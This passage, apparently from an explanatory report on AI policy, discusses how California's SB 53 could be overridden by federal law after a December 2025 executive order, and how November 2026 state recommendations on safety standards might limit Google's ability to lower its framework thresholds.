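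The California law may change. Federal law overrides it where the two conflict, and Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims at a single national policy on AI. Wiener argues that SB 53 would make a good national standard. California is also considering stricter rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. If the state set such standards, Google could still revise its framework, but it could no longer lower its thresholds below the state's.
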